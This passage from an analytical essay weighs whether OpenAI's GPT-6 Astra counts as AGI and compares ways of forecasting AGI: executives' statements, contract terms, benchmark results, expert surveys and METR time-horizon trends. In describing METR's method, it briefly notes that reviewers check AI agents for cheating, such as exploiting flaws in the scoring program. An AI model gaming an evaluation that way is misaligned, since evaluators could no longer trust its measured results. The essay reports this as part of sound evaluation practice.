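Brockman made his most careful statement before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He recalled that OpenAI had once expected everyone to recognize the moment AGI arrived, and said it "hasn't played out like that at all". He thought the AGI era had begun, and that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". He was predicting what people would accept as AGI, and he didn't single out Astra.

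Brockman went further in a briefing for reporters, saying "I think we're there", though he left readers to decide for themselves (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", which became the headline of Fried's report for Axios (2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). But when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). OpenAI did not officially call Astra AGI (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*).

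On 6 September, NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang posted that AGI had arrived and mentioned the 100,000 NVIDIA chips used to train Astra (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). NVIDIA profits when people believe that more chips produce more intelligence, and another 400,000 were on the way (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Huang had made a similar claim in March on a podcast covered by Fortune (2026), where the standard was whether an AI could build a company worth $1 billion. If AGI already existed in March, it cannot have arrived with Astra in September unless Huang had changed the standard.

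Neither man offered a test for AGI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Altman's view can be reconciled with Brockman's, because an executive can apply a term with no agreed meaning to a new product and nobody can prove him wrong.

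### The clause in the Microsoft contract

A formal declaration of AGI could once have been worth billions of dollars. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI gave it rights to use all of OpenAI's technology except AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI. The contract also reportedly defined AGI as a system capable of generating $100 billion in profits. That definition depends on commercial success rather than ability, so a narrow product could meet it by selling extremely well.

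OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so. The date of verification therefore still affected how much OpenAI would pay. If a hypothetical company earned $50 billion a year and owed its partner 20% of it until AGI was verified, verification a year earlier would let the company keep $10 billion that would otherwise go to its partner.

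A further agreement in April 2026 removed the trigger. OpenAI's payments, which are subject to a total cap, now continue until 2030 regardless of what its technology can do, and Microsoft's license lasts until 2032. Siegler reports that Brockman mentioned the change at the briefing and said the term no longer had any contractual effect.

Anyone forecasting an official announcement of AGI, rather than AGI itself, has to consider the companies' incentives. Under the old terms, OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it. Now OpenAI has little to lose by declaring AGI, and doing so may help it sell a product, so a declaration would be weaker evidence that AGI has arrived.

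### Which tests Astra had taken

On 10 September, the AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence over the decades. It found that no test was generally accepted and that the evidence for Astra was uneven.

Astra itself was scored on some tests. Apart from its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with software that kept its reasoning, it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 57.2% on the academic questions of Humanity's Last Exam (with tools), and 41.4% on AutomationBench. It also scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. This was a clear improvement on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes per task, while Astra took about 40. Still, Astra got more than a quarter of the tasks wrong, and a worker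 with that error rate would need a lot of checking.

For other tests, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models. One was Turing's imitation game. Another was the Lovelace Test, which asks whether a system can create something that its designers cannot account for through its design. (Modern language models may pass this one too easily, because their designers can rarely trace how any particular output came about.)

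A new model cannot always do everything its predecessors could. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wants, according to *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz had thought AI was past that stage. A tester who relied on results from older models would have missed this weakness.

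The AGI Society adds that nobody had tested Astra directly on some other proposed aspects of intelligence. It considers older proposals, including the coffee test and Nilsson's employment test, neither of which Astra could pass without a robot.

Evidence cited for one system can also come from a different one. Around the time of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. The result is strong evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but, as the AGI Society notes, it does not show that Astra could have found the proof.

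### Ten tasks and a threshold of eight

Gary Marcus had a more concrete test in mind. In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. The terms are in Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, which both men agreed would be strong evidence that AI had become general. They divided the tasks into three groups, which correspond to the order of their list:

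| Standard | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or by talking to a non-expert |
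| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries; translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

The bet excludes physical tasks, partly so that it doesn't depend on advances in hardware. A system may be adjusted for different tasks, but ten unrelated systems would not count. A panel of judges decides whether each task is feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A task can therefore count even if nobody has built a system for it.

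Brundage's side of the bet is $20,000 and Marcus's is $2,000, with the money going to charity. If *p* is the chance that AI does eight tasks in time, Brundage breaks even when

*p* × $2,000 = (1 − *p*) × $20,000

which gives *p* = 10/11, or about 91%. The odds reflect Brundage's confidence, and the two men warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

The threshold is high because only six tasks are at the level of ordinary adults or experts, so a system that does all six still needs two from the last group. Most people could not do any task in that group. Someone who writes a competent legal brief, follows films and learns games quickly is generally intelligent by any normal standard, but would fail this test. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* similarly objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence. It also points out that Marcus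 helped write the definition based on a well-educated adult, which does not require prizewinning screenplays.

In early 2025, Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. On the day Astra came out, he wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them, and that he would like to see whether Astra could make progress. His statement doesn't settle the bet, because he was describing what he had seen, and the judges must decide what is feasible. Some of the tasks may be close to being solved. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the last task, although the judges would require success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

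Marcus otherwise responded fairly warmly to Astra, calling it impressive and probably a genuine advance. He was especially pleased that it built explicit symbolic models of the ARC-AGI-3 games, because he had argued for years that AI needed such models. He thought the key question was how robust this ability is, but he couldn't answer it because OpenAI had said little about how Astra works and had given early access to enthusiasts but not to skeptics. He was much harsher about Huang's post three days later. Forrester quotes him as objecting that it contained "no evidence and no definitions".

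### Whether general AI is already here

Some researchers think the debate about Astra came years too late. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that general AI had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. In Musser's article, Agüera y Arcas adds that language may be an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much wider range of abilities. A person with brain damage can lose the ability to speak and still play chess or compose music, but language models have no clean division between language and reasoning, and they can use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

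This is a good argument that language models are general in the sense of being open-ended, but it does not answer the objection from Morris and colleagues about reliability.

Goertzel and Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that important abilities are still missing. Bach thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet, or use vast computing power to answer simple questions. It would be more compact than a person, have read far less, and learn and reason much better. That is a reasonable goal for AI research but too strict a definition of human-level AI, because no human would meet it.

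Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it did only things he could do himself, but faster. This is an odd objection to calling it AGI, since a machine that can do what an accomplished scientist does, at higher speed, sounds a lot like AGI. His stronger objection is that Astra lacks a creative spark. Whether that disqualifies it depends on whether the definition requires the creativity of an inventor or of an average adult.

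Two academics quoted by Information Age also rejected the claim. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expects people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He holds that AGI must match every human mental ability, so one such failure would rule Astra out. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argues that no definition is stable enough to judge Astra by. She finds OpenAI's other description of AGI, as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", too vague to measure. She concludes that Astra has not achieved AGI, but her argument supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody can say either way until someone picks a definition.

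The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares AGI to a region whose borders blur as one drives toward it. A driver may never be able to say when the car crossed the border, but can still say which towns it has passed. Similarly, people may never be able to say when a system became AGI, but can still say which particular definitions it has met.

### A procedure, applied to Astra

A verdict on any system can follow four steps.

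1. **Fix the definition first.** Someone who chooses it after seeing the results can get almost any answer.
2. **Say what is on trial.** It could be the model alone, the model with its usual software, or everything the company has built.
3. **List the parts of the definition that nobody has tested.** Results from older or stronger models don't fill these gaps.
4. **Give a separate verdict for each definition.** The options are "met", "not met" and "undecided".

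The second step matters for Astra mainly because of memory. Stratechery's interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning rather than one that writes things down. Brockman, who was judging the whole system, replied that how it remembers is a detail as long as it can learn and adapt to what people need, and that written notes had worked surprisingly well. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly do not count notes as a substitute for memory, so a product that meets Brockman's standard could fail theirs.

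OpenAI's launch results left a notable gap in the evidence for the third step. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* notes that they omitted one of the company's own benchmarks for economic work. Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, results on that benchmark would have been among the most relevant evidence the company could have published.

The table judges Astra together with the software that OpenAI provides, using the evidence from around its launch.

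| Definition | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging AGI, roughly the 2023 standard of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Chatbots had already reached it in 2023 | Met |
| Competent AGI | Excellent mathematics and weaker computer use, but no agreed set of tasks | Undecided |
| A well-educated adult, as defined by Hendrycks and colleagues | No official score; memory seems to rely on notes | Probably not met |
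| Learning any skill as efficiently as people do | Success on short games; no test of skills that take months | Undecided |
| OpenAI's charter | Too little evidence about most kinds of work | Undecided |
| The LEAP panel's AGI | 72.6% on computer use, where the panel requires 90% of the tasks in every office job | Almost certainly not met |
| HLMI | Includes physical tasks | Not met |
| Eight of the ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage | No known success on any task at launch | Probably not met |

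As with ARC-AGI-3, it is easier to show that a system falls short of AGI than to show that it qualifies. This is one reason skeptics can usually cite a specific failure, while enthusiasts tend to talk more broadly about an era of AGI.

An undecided verdict also changes the forecast, because some of the probability then belongs to the present. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that Competent AGI already exists and, if it doesn't, a 50% chance that it will arrive by 2030. The chance that it exists by 2030 is

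0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

A forecaster who ignored the first possibility would give 2030 as the median, although their own beliefs imply an earlier date.

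## Forecasting by asking experts

The simplest way to forecast general AI is to ask people who know the field. Turning their answers into a date takes several steps, and each one can move the date by years.

### How answers become a date

Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published in leading AI venues the year before. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in 2025, they contacted about 20,000 people for the 2023 survey, and 2,778 responded. They offered $50 and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that the invitation would not mainly attract people with strong views about AI's risks.

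The next step is to decide how to ask. A full forecast is a curve that gives the chance of arrival by each year, but few people could write one down, so surveyors ask for three points on it. Grace and colleagues did this in two ways and assigned respondents to one or the other at random:

- **Fixed years.** What is the chance of HLMI (machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people) within 10, 20 and 40 years?
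- **Fixed probabilities.** In how many years will the chance reach 10%, 50% and 90%?

The two versions produce different answers, although both concern the same curve. In 2023, the median respondent to the first version gave HLMI a 30% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. The median respondent to the second version gave it a 50% chance within 20 years. The first version, which fixes the years, has produced later dates in every edition of the survey.

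The surveyors then fit a smooth curve to each person's three points. Grace and colleagues used gamma distributions, a family of lopsided curves with two adjustable numbers, which cannot always match three points exactly. AI Impacts reanalyzed the data and found a respondent who had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. But most fits were acceptable, and more flexible curves hardly changed the overall result.

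The last step is to combine the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person *i* gives for arrival by year *t*, the combined forecast of *n* people is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the headline date is the year when F(t) reaches 50%. This is not the same as the middle person's date. If three people give 5%, 10% and 90% for arrival by 2040, the mean is 35% but the median is 10%. AI Impacts prefers the median, though with very little confidence that it is better. For this survey, the median gives later dates than the mean at low probabilities and earlier dates at high ones.

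Averaging the years directly would not work because a few enormous answers would dominate the result. The mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was about 1,300 years, and the mean for full automation of labor, which defines the same event by occupations, was about 784,000 years.

### The 2022 and 2023 surveys

Grace and colleagues have published three surveys with nearly identical questions about these two events.

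| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2022 survey had 738 respondents from two conferences, and the 2023 survey had 2,778 from six venues. About one in six people contacted for each survey took part. The forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in little more than a year. The wider sample does not explain the change, because in 2023 researchers from the original two conferences had much the same views as the other respondents. A more likely cause is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released between the two surveys.

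Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. Both surveys covered 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. The forecast dates for these milestones moved one year earlier on average, though eleven of them moved later. Part of the difference arises because dates only a few years away have less room to move. Still, if respondents had based their HLMI dates on progress in particular tasks, the two kinds of forecast would probably have changed by more similar amounts. The thirteen-year shift may have come more from a new general impression of AI.

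The combined dates also hide wide disagreement. When AI Impacts pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, the middle half of respondents gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance of full automation by 2048. The narrow band around the average curve in the published charts shows only how precisely the survey measured that average. With enough respondents, the band would be narrow even if they disagreed widely.

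Grace ran the survey again in 2024, and at the end of October 2025 she said the results were "coming soon". The 2023 figures appear to be the latest she has published, so the most widely quoted survey of AI researchers is now three years old.

### Why tasks and occupations get different dates

The puzzling 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation does not come from the curve fitting, since it is already there in the raw answers. These are the medians from 2023:

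| What respondents estimated | HLMI (tasks) | Full automation (occupations) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation) | 50% | 10% |

The last row of the table suggests that the HLMI question's assumption of undisrupted science explains only a small part of the gap. Suppose someone gives HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years if science continues, and thinks that HLMI would bring full automation with it. For that person to give full automation only a 10% chance within 50 years, the chance of science continuing undisturbed can be at most

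0.10 / 0.50 = 20%

It is hard to believe that the typical AI researcher expects a major disruption to science with 80% probability.

The questions about particular jobs that came just before the one on full automation probably matter more. A future survey could test this explanation by asking one group to name the hardest task to automate and then give a date for HLMI.

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may also think a job involves more than its tasks. A surgeon, for instance, takes responsibility for a patient and deals with whatever goes wrong.

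Opinions about the full automation of occupations are also polarized. For 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents gave it a probability near zero and another gave it a probability near one. The averaged curve, which describes neither group, reaches 20% in 2051 and does not reach 80% until 2843.

AI Impacts recommends treating the two questions as one and giving them equal weight, which puts the 50% date at 2073. It argues that people will otherwise quote whichever date they like. It looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that gave at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Pooling prevents this selection, but 2073 is a compromise between two groups of answers that differ for unknown reasons, so readers learn more from seeing both dates.

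### The expert panel's forecast in spring 2026

The LEAP panel answers a new set of questions every month or so, so researchers can follow the same people over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's first report, covers 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys about 60 superforecasters and a large sample of the American public.

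In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked how likely it was that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, under the definition based on non-physical work. It then asked when this would happen, assuming that it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median arrival year of 2047 under the same assumption.

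The year 2050 is therefore a conditional median. Multiplying by 0.8 gives the approximate chance without the assumption that AGI arrives this century:

| By the end of | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between them puts the unconditional median near 2057. Quoting 2050 as the unconditional median therefore makes the panel's forecast about seven years too early.

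The conversion is approximate because the 80% and the 50% are medians of separate answers, and the expert in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. The table below shows three invented panels of three experts each. Each product is an expert's chance of AGI before 2100 multiplied by that expert's chance of AGI by 2050 if it comes at all.

| Panel | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Median overall chance by 2050 |
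|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% × 20% = 10% | 80% × 50% = 40% | 95% × 90% = 86% | 40% |
| B | 50% × 50% = 25% | 80% × 20% = 16% | 95% × 90% = 86% | 25% |
| C | 50% × 90% = 45% | 80% × 20% = 16% | 95% × 50% = 48% | 45% |

All three panels have the same medians for the separate answers, 80% and 50%. Multiplying those gives 40%, which is correct only for panel A, where the experts who are surest that AGI will come also expect it soonest. The real panel is probably closer to A than to C, since anyone who expects AGI soon has little reason to doubt that it will come this century. The institute could remove the uncertainty by multiplying each expert's own answers before taking the median.

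The range from 2039 to 2065 reflects the typical expert's own uncertainty, which is different from disagreement among experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* separates the two in its analysis of the early waves. The spread of a pooled forecast, measured as a variance, has two parts:

total variance = average variance of each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' average answers

Each part made up about half of the total. If the same is true for AGI, the experts' pooled forecasts would span a considerably wider range than the median expert's.

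The panel also rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, a "technology of the century" such as electricity, 24% to level 9, which includes agriculture, and 11% to level 10, which includes the rise of humans. Levels 9 and 10 together have a 35% chance, while the converted forecast gives AGI only about 20% by 2039. The comparison is loose because the first figure is a mean and the second comes from medians, but it suggests that some experts think AI could matter as much as agriculture without meeting the panel's definition of AGI, which requires competence in every office job.

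The institute has since published two more waves. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth, on catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth, on possible benefits. The spring figures appear to be the panel's most recent forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

### Whether current methods are enough

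The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked about methods instead of dates in a survey for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

This result does not imply any particular date for AGI, though people often cite it as evidence that AGI is far away. A researcher who thinks scaling will fail could still expect someone to find the missing idea next year, and one who thinks scaling will work could believe the necessary computers will not exist until 2060.

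"Current approaches" is also ambiguous. Since the survey, AI companies have made much more use of training in which models learn to reason at length before answering. Some respondents would call that a new method, and others more scaling. Still, the survey shows that most of these researchers did not expect AGI to come from just building bigger versions of the systems they knew.

### Whether experts are good forecasters

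People who understand how AI works may not be able to predict how fast it will improve. Grace and colleagues note that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. Only 7.6% reported having thought extensively about when smarter-than-human machines will arrive, so most of the others presumably gave quick guesses.

The evidence on whether trained forecasters predict better than subject experts is mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts performed about equally on 38 short-term questions in a 2022 tournament. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that both groups more recently underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters did so by a wider margin. Neither result shows who is better at predicting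 events decades away.

The choice of experts can affect a forecast more than their skill does. Epoch AI, which researches AI trends, describes one group of forecasters in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Epoch AI roughly characterizes them as junior AI professionals with views common among people who work on AI safety. Their median date for HLMI is 17 years earlier than the one from Grace's 2023 survey.

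*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may also include too many optimists, since people who doubt a field's potential are less likely to work in it. Grace tried to measure a narrower problem, whether researchers who respond differ from those who do not. People who studied in Asia as undergraduates were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and they expected HLMI sooner. A representative sample would therefore probably have given a somewhat earlier date.

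In the two main surveys, the researchers in 2023 put HLMI at 2047, while the panel's converted date for AGI is about 2057. This order is odd because HLMI is harder to achieve in most respects, since it includes physical work and allows no gaps. However, the panel's AGI must beat highly skilled professionals, be on sale and win a vote, all of which could delay it. The surveys also used different people and combined their answers differently, so nobody can say how much of the ten-year difference comes from the definitions.

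### A survey question that went wrong

In its first wave, in 2025, the panel considered three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. Even in the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and could make a three-minute song as good as a major label's. Critics objected that people who expected less progress had no suitable option, and that calling this scenario "slow" would make fast progress seem normal.

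One of the panel report's authors replied that the institute had asked for the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The author added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. This is a reasonable defense of the question as a rough sorting exercise, but the labels may still have influenced the answers.

A more serious problem was that the institute reported a share as a probability. Panelists had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, but the institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. One panelist might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", because people will interpret the evidence differently. Another might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would answer 23%, although the first is sure that most of the panel will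 reject the rapid scenario.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report and launch post after titotal and others pointed this out, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The report now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids this mistake by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, although that is still a probability about how the panel will vote.

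### How quickly the answers go out of date

The eighth wave included a question about time horizons, the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon for software tasks at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation organization METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already most of the increase that the median expert predicted by the end of the year, and some experts may not have answered the survey yet.

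Long-range forecasts can look just as wrong in hindsight. In 2025, a quarter of the panel's experts put AI's chance of solving one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040 at about 30% or less. OpenAI's systems solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in 2026.

Panelists change their minds when the institute asks them again. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts who took part both times raised their average rating of AI's importance in 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on Silver's scale, and the superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. Their date for AGI may also have moved since the release of GPT-6 Astra, but the panel gave its spring answers almost four months before that release.

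## Forecasting by extending measured trends

A forecaster can measure how fast AI is improving and extend the trend, instead of asking people for a date. This requires a quantity with several years of data, its rate of growth, and the value at which general AI would exist. Researchers have good data on the first two, but the third is mostly guesswork.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend is the time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

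1. METR assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded. Where METR has no reliable times, it mostly uses experts' estimates.
3. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers check for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring program.
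4. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which shows how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^k]

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls with length. The 80% horizon is then h / 4^(1/k). Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and k is 0.86. Its 80% horizon is 2 hours, and its 99% horizon is only about 3 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

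A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

### Doubling times and the January 2026 revision

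METR originally found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the number of tasks in the test from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also moved to different testing software, which made little difference.

| Period | Doubling time, first version | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
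|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using old scores for the earliest models |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The recent trend became steeper because the new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for new ones. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. Neither model had changed, so using a different but equally reasonable set of tasks can shorten the estimated doubling time by about a fifth.

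Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, but that beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. An AI's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could explain some of the fast growth in 2024, when the best models' horizons were in the easier range below 30 minutes. It doesn't explain why the horizon then doubled every 3.7 months, from 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later.

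### Whether the tasks can still measure the best models

A time horizon is hard to measure when a model succeeds at almost every task. The point where the curve crosses 50% then lies beyond most of the data, and small changes in a few results shift it a lot. Even under version 1.1, the upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

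METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new set of tasks as "nearly saturated". On 8 May, METR added the preview of Anthropic's Mythos model and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. This suggests that the model's 50% horizon was around 16 hours or more, at least five times its 80% horizon of 3.1 hours.

METR updated the chart again on 20 November with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who made the update, warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measuring this progress is getting harder. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, presumably at 50% success, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows about tenfold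 a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original doubling time of seven months.

### From hours to a work-year

A date follows from three numbers:

months until the target = doubling time in months × log₂(target / current horizon)

Reaching an 80% horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours, from 3.1 hours in May 2026 would require 645-fold growth, or about 9.3 doublings. That would take about 37 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and about 65 months if it doubles every seven. The table also gives results for a three-year target of 6,000 hours and for the newest horizon, taking a work week as 40 hours. Dates count from the month METR published the measurement.

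| Starting horizon | Target | Doublings | 3.6 months each | 4 months each | 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours at 80% success (May 2026) | 1 year | 9.3 | February 2029 | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success (May 2026) | 3 years | 10.9 | August 2029 | December 2029 | September 2032 |
| 40 hours at 50% success (November 2026) | 1 year | 5.6 | July 2028 | October 2028 | March 2030 |
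| 40 hours at 50% success (November 2026) | 3 years | 7.2 | January 2029 | April 2029 | February 2031 |

The last two rows give earlier dates mainly because they set a lower standard, which an AI could meet while still failing half of its year-long projects. If the newest 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, it is about 8 hours, and at four months per doubling it would reach a work-year in July 2029. That is only a month later than the date from the May measurement, so the newest value doesn't change the forecast much if the doubling time stays the same.

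Errors in the starting value matter less than errors in the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months if the horizon doubles every four months. Using a doubling time of seven months instead of four delays the forecast date for a work-year horizon by 28 months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the reanalysis, though ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks.

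### Why Kokotajlo lowered the target

Nobody has measured what horizon an AI would need before a company could do without its programmers. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo cut his median estimate of the 80% horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would keep in preference to its human engineers. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he lowered the estimate because he was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6.

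As late as April, the longest measured 80% horizon was an hour and a half. If a model with such a short horizon was already so useful, an AI could presumably become more valuable than the engineers before it could handle three-year projects alone. People can also divide a long project into shorter ones, though this works badly when each fix reveals a new problem.

Cutting the target to a third removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3). That brings the date forward by about six months if each doubling takes four months, and by about eleven if each takes seven. Kokotajlo also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which has a larger effect. With a one-year target and the May starting point, that change alone brings the date forward by 14 months.

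The change of target rested on a judgment about one model, Opus 4.6, and someone less impressed by it could reasonably have kept the old target. In August, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it was unclear what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. It now also uses trends in how much AI speeds up programmers and in AI companies' revenue.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

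A time horizon depends on one set of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, instead combines many benchmarks into one scale. It assumes that each model has a single capability and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a steepness, so that

expected score = logistic[steepness × (capability − difficulty)]

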